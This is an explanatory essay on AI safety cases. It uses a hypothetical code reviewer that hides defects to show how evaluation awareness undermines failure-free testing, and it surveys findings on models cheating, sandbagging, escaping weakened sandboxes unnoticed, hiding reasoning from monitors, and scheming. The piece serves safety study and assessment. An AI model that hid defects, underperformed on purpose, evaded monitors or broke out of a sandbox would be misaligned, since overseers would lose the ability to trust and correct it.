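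Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking of their hazards to people inside AI companies. They think estimates of likelihood and severity would give a false impression of precision without records of incidents, monitoring and reviews, which the companies do not publish. Mylius considers expert judgement the most suitable basis for ranking when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Because STPA links every unsafe action to a loss, a company can at least deal with the worst losses first.

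Ranking by severity is a reasonable way to decide where to start, but a company can't use it to decide whether it has enough protections. The waterworks could install a protection for every scenario on its list and still not know how likely the tank is to overflow. For a conventional pump controller, test results could help estimate that likelihood. They could do the same for the AI reviewer only if the reviewer behaved in tests as it does in operation.

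## What failure-free tests show when a model suspects it is being tested

If a conventional pump controller passes thousands of tests without failing, the waterworks can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible. The same calculation would give a misleadingly low figure for the AI code reviewer if the reviewer were more honest whenever it suspected a test. The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test during actual tests and during ordinary work.

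### The arithmetic for an ordinary system

Suppose a controller fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p needs enough tests that a controller with exactly that failure probability would pass them all only one time in a hundred:

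(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

For small p this is about 4.6/p tests, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a thousand uses takes 4,603 tests without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used similar reasoning to argue that testing cannot support the most ambitious claims about software reliability. Some aircraft systems have a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Demonstrating this at 99 per cent confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 500,000 years on a single computer.

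The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the system is as likely to fail in a test as in real use. For a pump controller, engineers can nearly meet the second assumption by drawing test cases at random from recorded water levels.

### Adjusting for suspicion

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test. In the simplest case, a model never fails when it suspects a test and fails with probability q when it does not. Let T be the share of tests in which it suspects one, and D the share of real uses in which it does. Then:

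- probability of failure per test = (1 − T)q
- probability of failure per real use = (1 − D)q

The engineer wants the failure probability in real use to be below p, so q must be below p/(1 − D). The failure probability in tests must then be below p(1 − T)/(1 − D). Substituting this for p in the earlier formula gives the number of tests:

n ≈ (4.6/p) × (1 − D)/(1 − T)

The last fraction is the adjustment. Some values are:

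| Share of tests in which the model suspects a test (T) | D = 0 | D = 0.5 | D = T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

If the model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of tests but never in real use, the engineer needs about 115,000 tests instead of 4,603. Only about 184 of the original 4,603 would be tests the model did not suspect, and 184 tests without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in 40 uses.

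In the last column, the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of its real work as well, and it needs no extra tests because its suspicion restrains it equally in both places. Suspicion increases the number of tests needed only to the extent that it is more common in tests than in use. Volkswagen's diesels distinguished laboratory tests from road use almost perfectly, and with T at 1 and D at 0, no number of laboratory tests would have been enough.

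When T is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the number of tests needed. An engineer who estimates T at 0.96 when it is really 0.98 will run half as many tests as necessary.

### Suspicion can also make a model worse

The formula assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but in the July attack Mythos 5 treated its real targets as simulated, which suggests that suspicion can make behavior worse. If a model misbehaves mainly when it thinks its situation is simulated, and thinks this more often in tests than in use, it will fail more often in tests. Passing tests without a failure would then be stronger evidence of safety than the ordinary calculation implies.

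The same model could show both patterns, acting carelessly when it thinks it is in a hacking exercise and carefully when it thinks someone is assessing its character. An engineer therefore has to ask what kind of test the model suspects, because a single figure for "evaluation awareness" could combine suspicions that have opposite effects.

D is not always zero, because a model can suspect a test while it acts on real systems, as in Anthropic's four incidents. Those incidents were tests that had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model suspects a test while doing ordinary office work.

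Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because the suspicion could explain the behaviour.

### Waiting for high stakes

A system that fails on purpose can also violate the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose the waterworks runs all 4,603 tests of its code reviewer in a quiet week with no release due. The reviewer hides defects only to protect a deadline, so it reports every defect in these tests. Because all the tests share the same conditions, the waterworks learns only how the reviewer behaves in that one week, and more tests in the same week would add almost nothing.

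The failures would also cluster. A failure rate of one in a thousand could mean one isolated failure in every thousand reviews, or 50 failures in 50,000 reviews, all in the same week before a release. A sample of ordinary weeks could easily miss the second pattern.

The same problem affects the choice of test scenarios. A figure of 96 per cent could mean that every scenario has a 96 per cent chance of arousing suspicion on each run, or that 96 scenarios in a hundred always arouse it and four never do. In the second case, repeating the 96 doesn't show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, and thousands of runs of the other four show this in only four situations.

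If a model is more likely to fail when the stakes are high, the risk also can't be calculated from its failure rate alone, even if that rate is known exactly. Suppose that a missed defect would cost £1 million in one review out of a thousand and £10 in each of the others. A reviewer that fails once at random in those thousand reviews causes an expected loss of about £1,010. A reviewer that fails only in the £1 million review has the same failure rate but causes a loss of £1 million.

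### How often models suspect a test

The 96 per cent figure comes from a real model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from the institute's tests of new models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

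This figure counts the episodes in which the model raised the question of whether it was being tested. The model may not always have concluded that it was, and its behavior may not have changed when it did. T in the formula is the share of tests in which suspicion prevents a failure, so it could be much lower than this figure. It could also be slightly higher, because Anthropic noted that the earlier Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was "not always verbalized". No matching figure exists for ordinary use, so D is unknown.

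*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (T. Cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures whether treating a situation as a test affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated test, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

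If each of those choices prevented a failure, and the model never suspected a test in real use, the adjustment would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75. With the 96 per cent figure it was 25. The two percentages come from different tests, but the gap shows how much the adjustment depends on the definition of suspicion. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates in which direction, or by how much, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. This omission is serious because the calculation would then count a decision to word an answer more carefully the same as a decision not to use a stolen password.

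Researchers can measure the effect more directly by changing only what they tell the model about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

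If every test contained such a line and no real task did, tests would understate the cheating about fivefold. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a warning to behave well, whether or not the model already suspected a test. But peralice also tried an ordinary programming task with flaws in its grading, and Fable 5.2 exploited them, although it hardly ever cheated in most of the purpose-built tests.

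### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 includes a large improvement that is hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The tests used a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

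Suspicion alone could explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent if Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5 and suspicion prevented 92 per cent of its escapes (1 − 3.1/39). That share would have to be higher if suspicion had already restrained Mythos 5. AISI's figure of 96 per cent is high enough to allow this, but Anthropic's internal measure makes it less likely, since suspicion shaped a choice in fewer than half of the transcripts. Better training therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement, but these figures don't show how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about the role of suspicion in the July attack, which both have investigated.

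AISI's own sandbox test measured models' ability to escape rather than their inclination to. AISI told models to try to escape under a monitor that had access to their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off and refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so about 16 per cent of all episodes, including refusals, ended in an undetected escape. The monitor detected almost every attempt that required the most complicated steps.

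If tests cannot show that attempts are rare, a developer has to rely more on catching them, and this seems to be getting harder, based on AISI's figures. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### When the suspicion is no longer written down

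Most estimates of T depend at least partly on what a model writes while reasoning. This is convenient when the model states its suspicion openly. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that evaluators were reading its reasoning. But the same article reports an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor is watching.

Training could also remove this evidence by accident. If a developer discouraged a model from writing that it might be in a test, the measured T could fall from 96 per cent to 20 per cent even though the model still suspected tests as often as before. With D at 0, the adjustment would appear to shrink from 25 to 1.25, and the developer would run a twentieth of the tests it needed.

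Greater ability makes the problem worse even without such an accident, because a more capable model has less need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, and did so without written working. The previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this kind of ability to better initial training and to some changes in model design. It predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, although it describes its measures as imperfect.

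### Putting a likelihood on purposeful failure

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for such assessments and then decides by "vibes".

The history of the rating gives this complaint some support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" that September, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change was sensible, but it did not come from a calculation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also states its likelihoods in words. It rates severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown as "very unlikely", for example. One of its four reasons is the assessment of the models themselves, and the others concern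 earlier models and the training process. A model that recognised every test would therefore weaken the argument but not defeat it. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

A rate would be harder to justify, because it depends on what one counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as severe, which makes four in all, or one in 120 million. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. None of these fractions is the probability that a model will do something similar in a customer's office next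 year.

The nuclear and aerospace industries use *probabilistic risk assessment* when accidents are too rare to count. Analysts trace the events that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate the probability of each step. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that the usual version does not suit AI, because a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. An AI may also discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had listed, so its failure probability can change during use.

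They therefore propose broad bands, such as "between 1 and 10 per cent", with a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each. To apply this to the code reviewer, an analyst might split the risk into three steps:

1. The reviewer has learned to conceal defects: 1 to 10 per cent.
2. If so, it conceals a dangerous one this year: 10 to 100 per cent.
3. If it does, the other protections fail: 1 to 10 per cent.

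Multiplying the lower ends gives one chance in 100,000, and multiplying the upper ends gives one in 100. This range may be too wide to settle whether the risk is acceptable, but it shows where better evidence would help. The third step is the easiest to improve, because the company can test its other protections without the reviewer's cooperation.

The reviewer either has the disposition or does not, so the probability given to the first step is the analyst's confidence that it does, not a failure rate. Tests can change that confidence, but they change it less when the reviewer is more likely to suspect a test. Suppose an analyst starts at 10 per cent and runs 50 independent tests, each of which a dishonest reviewer would fail unless it suspected a test. If it has a 96 per cent chance of suspecting each one, it has a 13 per cent chance of passing all 50 (0.96⁵⁰). An honest reviewer would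 certainly pass, so a clean record lowers the analyst's estimate to about 1.4 per cent. If the dishonest reviewer recognises every test, the estimate stays at 10 per cent however many it passes.

Critics including Leveson and Thomas, and Carlucci and colleagues, have a good case that such numbers can look more precise than they are. Wisakanto and colleagues can reply that people already make these judgements, and that a documented band is easier to challenge than the word "low". That reply is persuasive as long as nobody later treats the band as a measurement. Two analysts could reasonably choose bands that differ by a factor of ten for the first step, and a test record without failures would not settle their disagreement if the model recognised the tests.

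For some decisions, the waterworks can avoid the disputed estimate by assuming the worst case, in which its reviewer conceals every defect. Suppose 20 programs a year contain a defect that would overfill the tank, and the float switch fails to cut the power one time in a thousand. The waterworks should then expect 0.02 overflows a year, or one every 50 years, and it can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing the reviewer's goals.

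An AI company can do the same calculation for its own research agents, with its monitor in place of the float switch. If an agent is assumed to always try to escape, AISI's result for the weakest sandbox would mean that nearly half of the attempts went unnoticed. That sandbox would be inadequate on its own under any plausible interpretation of the agent's test scores.

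## Apollo Research's sketch of a safety case against scheming

If the waterworks assumes that its reviewer conceals every defect, it can estimate the risk of a flood without knowing the reviewer's goals. In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues outlined a whole safety case based on a similar assumption. They start with an AI system that may be hiding its aims, rather than the list of possible failures that engineers normally start with, and work out what a developer would have to show to establish that the system is safe anyway.

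The sketch covers only catastrophes that an AI causes by scheming and leaves out misuse by people. One of its examples is a model that poisons its successor's training data. The announcement post, *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, concedes that the sketch lacks crucial details that a strong safety case would need.

### Removing intent from the calculation

Balesni and colleagues split the risk into three factors:

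P(catastrophe) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

Nobody can reliably measure the middle factor, which concerns intent. But no probability exceeds 1, so a developer can set this factor to 1 and still have an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that a model can scheme, and a 1 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it schemed. The risk is then at most 0.1 per cent. Analysts can accept this limit even if they disagree about how likely a model that can scheme is to do so.

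The developer also no longer needs to know how often the system has failed in the past. Instead, it tests what the AI could do if it tried. A company that makes safes similarly hires someone to break into a new design, since it would learn little from counting past burglaries. Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone could put accurate numbers into the formula yet, and use it mainly to organise the argument.

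### What the developer has to show

A developer can argue that the system is unable to scheme, that it could not cause a catastrophe by scheming even if nobody tried to stop it, or that the developer's safeguards would hold even if the system tried to defeat them. Evidence that the system is aligned can support any of these arguments, but Balesni and colleagues do not let a safety case rest mainly on such evidence, because researchers disagree about whether and how they can demonstrate alignment.

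| Claim | Main evidence | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot scheme | It fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires, and is not sandbagging | The tests measure that reasoning and bring out the system's full ability; a system without it could not cause this kind of catastrophe |
| The system could not cause a catastrophe by scheming | It fails tests of abilities such as sabotage and hacking, and is not sandbagging | The tests cover every relevant ability and bring out the system's full ability |
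| The system is aligned | It passes up staged chances to misbehave and is not faking, or its training had none of the features known to produce scheming | The tests or training studies cover enough possibilities; the developer can detect faking; nobody later changes the system in a way that makes scheming likelier |

Balesni and colleagues say that nobody had confidently satisfied many of these assumptions. For example, there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of dangerous abilities is complete. The developer doesn't have to list every fault, but must instead list every ability that could lead to a catastrophe, and could overlook one just as easily.

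To scheme, a model has to realise that someone with opposing goals can interfere with its goals. It must also be able to act on this, for instance by pretending to cooperate until a better moment or by evading its overseers. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms of this reasoning by how easily a monitor could detect it. *Visible* reasoning appears openly in the model's written output. *Obfuscated* reasoning also appears there, but in a disguised form, such as a code. *Hidden* reasoning has no written steps that a monitor can read.

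If the reviewer were unable to work out that a defect report would delay a release, the waterworks could argue that it cannot scheme. But even then the waterworks could not argue that the reviewer is incapable of causing harm, because to hide a flaw it only has to write "no defects". Arguments from inability work best for harms that require many difficult steps, and offer little reassurance about a system that already has a trusted job and can cause harm by leaving something out.

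### A worked example

Balesni and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI agent that can do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours. They expected such agents by early 2026. The agent works inside an AI company and prepares training data for other models, including one that copies invoices into spreadsheets. The agent could replace some payment addresses in the data with the address of a digital wallet it controls. A customer's model trained on this data might then send money to that wallet.

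In the example, the developer trains the agent on half of the tests for scheming, to make sandbagging harder, and then tests it on the other half. The agent does well on most of the tests of visible reasoning and shows a basic ability to disguise its reasoning. Since nobody will monitor this reasoning constantly while the agent works, the developer cannot claim that the agent is unable to scheme.

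The developer then simulates the job and instructs the agent to carry out the wallet attack. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the developer can't claim it is incapable of harm either and has to rely on safeguards.

The developer orders the agent to attack in the simulation, and so can measure its ability without waiting for it to misbehave on its own. This measurement doesn't require knowing whether the agent would ever choose to attack, which the simulation doesn't show. AISI's sandbox test works the same way.

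### A test of ability needs a willing subject

Telling a model to carry out an attack measures its full ability only if it does its best. So although the formula doesn't include intent, intent still affects the measurements that go into it. If the agent had failed at the wallet attack, it might have been incapable or sandbagging, and the blue team in the auditing game found sandbagging very hard to recognise.

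Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to rule out sandbagging. The developer could show that the model is incapable of it, monitor the model for signs of it, or train the model in a way that prevents it.

Apollo Research acknowledges that the argument that a model is incapable of sandbagging can become circular. Suppose a model gets almost every question wrong on a test of strategic reasoning. If the score is genuine, the model is probably too weak to have faked it, but a model strong enough to fake the score could have produced the same result. The developer therefore cannot use the score to show that the model did its best.

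Monitoring works while a model reasons openly in writing. The developer of a model capable of hidden reasoning would have to detect any intention to scheme in the model's internal activity. Apollo Research wrote in its summary of the sketch that no technique for doing this had yet proved robust enough to support a safety case.

Training the model on correct solutions restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers in the auditing game. Balesni and colleagues explain that for this to work in general, the model must be unable to resist the training, and the solutions must suit the model and come from a source at least as capable as the model at full strength. For example, if a model solves physics problems best by running simulations, training it only on algebraic solutions may make it switch to algebra and score below its real ability. On long tasks, a model might also notice that its situation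 differs from the training examples and start sandbagging again.

A developer can also test a series of models whose general ability rises in small steps. If a larger model suddenly does worse at hacking than a smaller one, it may be underperforming on purpose. This check does not depend only on the largest model's honesty, but it could miss a model that aimed for the score the trend predicted, and it is less reliable if ability jumps between one model and the next.

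### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans (*stealth*) and had a basic understanding of its own circumstances that it could act on (*situational awareness*). They tested Gemini for both and concluded that it lacked the capabilities it would need to cause such harm.

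Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) independently reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They also found no argument that ruled out sandbagging, although a model with some awareness of its situation might have had a reason to hide that awareness.

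Their more fundamental objection is to the stealth requirement, since a change can do great damage without being hidden. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but the changes did so much damage because they went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed.

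These were accidents, and DeepMind's argument concerns scheming, but a deliberate error that looks like an accidental one could pass the same ordinary checks. A model would not need exceptional stealth to introduce it. The AI reviewer at the waterworks has a trusted role of this kind.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for explaining its argument and some of the argument's weaknesses unusually clearly. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini or had intended it only as research.

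### Anthropic's narrower claim

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes a more limited argument from inability. It claims that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide a lasting misaligned goal from all of the company's checks, but does not claim that the model is unable to scheme.

Part of the evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read the reasoning, and 16 per cent without written reasoning. At the 18 per cent rate, the model would complete a plan that required only one such task almost one time in five, and a plan that required five about once in 5,300 attempts (0.18⁵), if the chances were independent.

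The model's real ability may also be higher than the 18 per cent result suggests. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this test, and accepts that sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage than on mathematics and programming, where training had rewarded good results. Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but did not trust the results because it had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability.

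Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 can't plan anything complicated without writing it down. When researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it did just as well, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden code. But the model did slightly better when given meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so it could do some useful computation without writing it down. Anthropic considers this ability much weaker than step-by-step written reasoning.

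METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and found that several of its supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. METR's confidence in its own conclusion depended partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A test of ability was supposed to make such evidence about the model's past behaviour unnecessary.

### An argument that expires

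Opus 4.6 sometimes miscalculated dates and accidentally deleted files. Anthropic treats these mistakes as indirect evidence that the model is too unreliable to keep a goal secret across many monitored conversations. Under ISO 21448, an engineer would call this weakness a performance insufficiency and try to remove it. But an argument from inability relies on the weakness as a protection, which the developer removes by improving the product.

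DeepMind's reviewers similarly point out that the safety case depends on models lacking some of the abilities developers are working to add, since planning and situational awareness make a model more useful. DeepMind expected its case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors over the next four months, but did not tie this period to any measurement that would show when the case had expired.

Anthropic had to revise its own argument within two months. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerns Claude Mythos Preview. This model was a larger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with those models. Mythos Preview also had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, so limits on its access were not enough to rule them out. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than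 for previous models".

The claim that leading models cannot scheme has since become harder to defend. In the July attack, Mythos 5 carried out a deception over several steps, which is much of what scheming requires. It was pursuing an assigned task, however, so the attack does not show that it could conceal a goal of its own for months. GPT-6 Astra can solve long mathematics problems without written working, which also weakens the argument that complicated plans must appear in writing, although planning sabotage may be a different skill.

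Claims that a model is incapable of serious harm have weakened too, since Mythos 5.2 often escaped from AISI's weakest sandbox unnoticed. Developers are also running out of tests that a model can fail for the ability to automate AI research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Such a survey draws on experience of ordinary work with the model, but it relies on judgement and covers only a short period. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, finds that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low that month, but less confidently.

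In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), safety engineers Barrett, Bloomfield and others adapt DeepMind's safety case to a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its code. They expect to remove the inability argument from any future version.

### Relying on alignment after all

As inability arguments weaken, developers have to rely more on safeguards or on evidence that a model would not try to cause harm. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview mainly estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Balesni and colleagues thought alignment was too poorly understood to be more than supporting evidence, but much of Anthropic's argument depends on it.

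For some harms, there may be little to rely on except the model's lack of inclination to cause them. Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 might quietly do poor work across many safety research projects. Each act would be simple, so the model's limited abilities offered little protection. Anthropic rated monitoring as a weak safeguard and the model's lack of inclination as a strong one. The waterworks would be in much the same position if it had no float switch and no other check on its reviewer.

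Developers use *honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave, to look for misaligned goals. Balesni and colleagues warn that a scheming model might pass because it detected the test, assessed the opportunity as too risky, or misbehaved only rarely. A model that took one opportunity in 10,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 honeypots, but would misbehave about 100 times over a million real opportunities.

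Developers can also try to train scheming out of a model. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried this at Apollo Research and OpenAI with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models written principles against covert action and deception, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. The 26 evaluations contained more than 180 test environments and differed substantially from the training.

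After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so it may explain part of the fall. To explain the whole fall for o3, it would have had to prevent about 97 per cent of covert actions (1 − 0.4/13). The training therefore probably changed more than the model's ability to recognise tests, but a developer could not safely assume that covert actions would be as rare in ordinary use.

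A model has less reason to suspect a test when it is monitored during ordinary use. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored, the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. In these cases it was trying to complete the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal.

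These results are encouraging if the monitors can recognise sandbagging. Anthropic tested one of its automated auditing tools on ten models it had instructed to behave in odd or undesirable ways, and the tool identified the behaviour in seven. One of the three models it missed was quietly underperforming on research, which the *Sabotage Risk Report* says could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

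## A safety case from York that treats deceptive alignment as a hazardous event

DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's about Opus 4.6 both concern finished models. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think a safety case should begin much earlier. They argue that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering but left out much of the work behind it. They sketch an alternative that treats *deceptive alignment* as one hazardous event among others. A deceptively aligned model behaves as intended during training and testing so that it can pursue a different goal later.

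### Justifying a release after the fact

The case that an aircraft is safe depends on decisions engineers made throughout its design, as well as on test flights and other tests, such as of what a bird strike does to a propeller. Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases by alignment researchers usually start with the finished model instead. The developer examines the model, finds no dangerous behaviour, and concludes that it can release it. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, focuses on deployment decisions and covers a fixed "deployment window".

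This weakens the researchers' reason for using safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, points out that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports AI safety cases only if AI developers adopt those industries' techniques as well as the term "safety case".

The neglected steps include decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, a company might choose a more capable design over one whose models reason in readable text. Its monitors would then have less to read for as long as the model is in use, and no test at release could change that. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider such risks before development starts.

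This approach might well have prevented the problem at the waterworks. The code reviewer learned to withhold defects by training on an archive of old reviews that nobody had read closely. Tests of the finished reviewer could easily miss this behavior. But an engineer who had to list the hazards of the training data before using it would have had a reason to read the archive, which does not change when someone inspects it.

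*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* supports this criticism. The reviewers write that DeepMind published no hazard analysis with its argument and did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They add that nobody in the aviation, nuclear power, car or medical device industries treats product tests as sufficient on their own.

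### The York argument from top to bottom

Feakins and colleagues set out their alternative in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that links claims to sub-claims and evidence. In GSN, a claim is called a *goal*, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* is a reference to data or results. They cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

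The diagram that Feakins and colleagues published is a template, with blanks for the details of a real system. It has five levels:

1. The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in the setting where people will use it. Catastrophic impact could mean large-scale, irreversible damage from malicious use, or a widespread loss of control.
2. The strategy is to go through a list of hazardous events. The diagram works through two: deceptive alignment, and output that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer also has to justify its confidence that the list is complete and relevant.
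3. Each hazardous event has its own goal, such as that the risk of deceptive alignment is "sufficiently controlled". The developer chooses between two published definitions of deceptive alignment.
4. Under each of these are three goals, for controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.
5. Specific claims, each with a solution, support the controls.

For the weapons branch, the developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model not to give dangerous answers, and monitor its output. The developer might also verify who users are before giving them full access.

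The solutions contain placeholders such as "X%" instead of results, so the diagram lists what a developer would have to find out and provides no evidence about any particular model.

### Deceptive alignment in a hazard log

Engineers track the hazards they still have to deal with in a *hazard log*, which a company can link to a list of actions for reducing each one. Adding deceptive alignment to the log would require somebody to choose controls for it and review them until the model went out of service. Otherwise, under IEC 61508, the safety and security teams could each leave a sandbagging model to the other.

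However, deceptive alignment is an odd hazardous event because, unlike a tank overflowing, it is a lasting property that a model may have for years before it causes any harm. The waterworks would do better to log "the reviewer passes a dangerous program" as the event and deceptive alignment as one possible cause, alongside incompetence. Feakins and colleagues notice a similar difficulty with badly specified goals, and ask whether such a goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only when the system is also scheming.

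It is also difficult to know when to close the entry. If the log lists a corroded valve, an engineer can inspect it without the corrosion interfering, but a deceptively aligned model could interfere with its own assessment, and a more capable one could produce more convincing evidence that it was safe.

The same model could distort the weapons branch. Suppose a developer filters the training data for a new model, which then gives 80 per cent fewer dangerous answers than the old one. The filtering may have worked, or the model may be sandbagging. The York diagram gives each hazardous event separate evidence, but deceptive alignment is a common cause that could make both branches look sound. The developer could correct this by labelling every test result in the weapons branch with the assumption that the model did its best.

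Engineers call the risk that remains after all their precautions *residual risk*. In Britain, the person responsible for a system has to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would take money, time and effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remains after OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training. But the models recognised tests more often after that training, so the developer would not know how large the remaining risk was.

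### Which evidence depends on the model

The branch on deceptive alignment has four specific claims. A deceptive model could affect the evidence for all of them, though not equally.

| Claim | Evidence that Feakins and colleagues propose | How a deceptive model could affect it |
|---|---|---|
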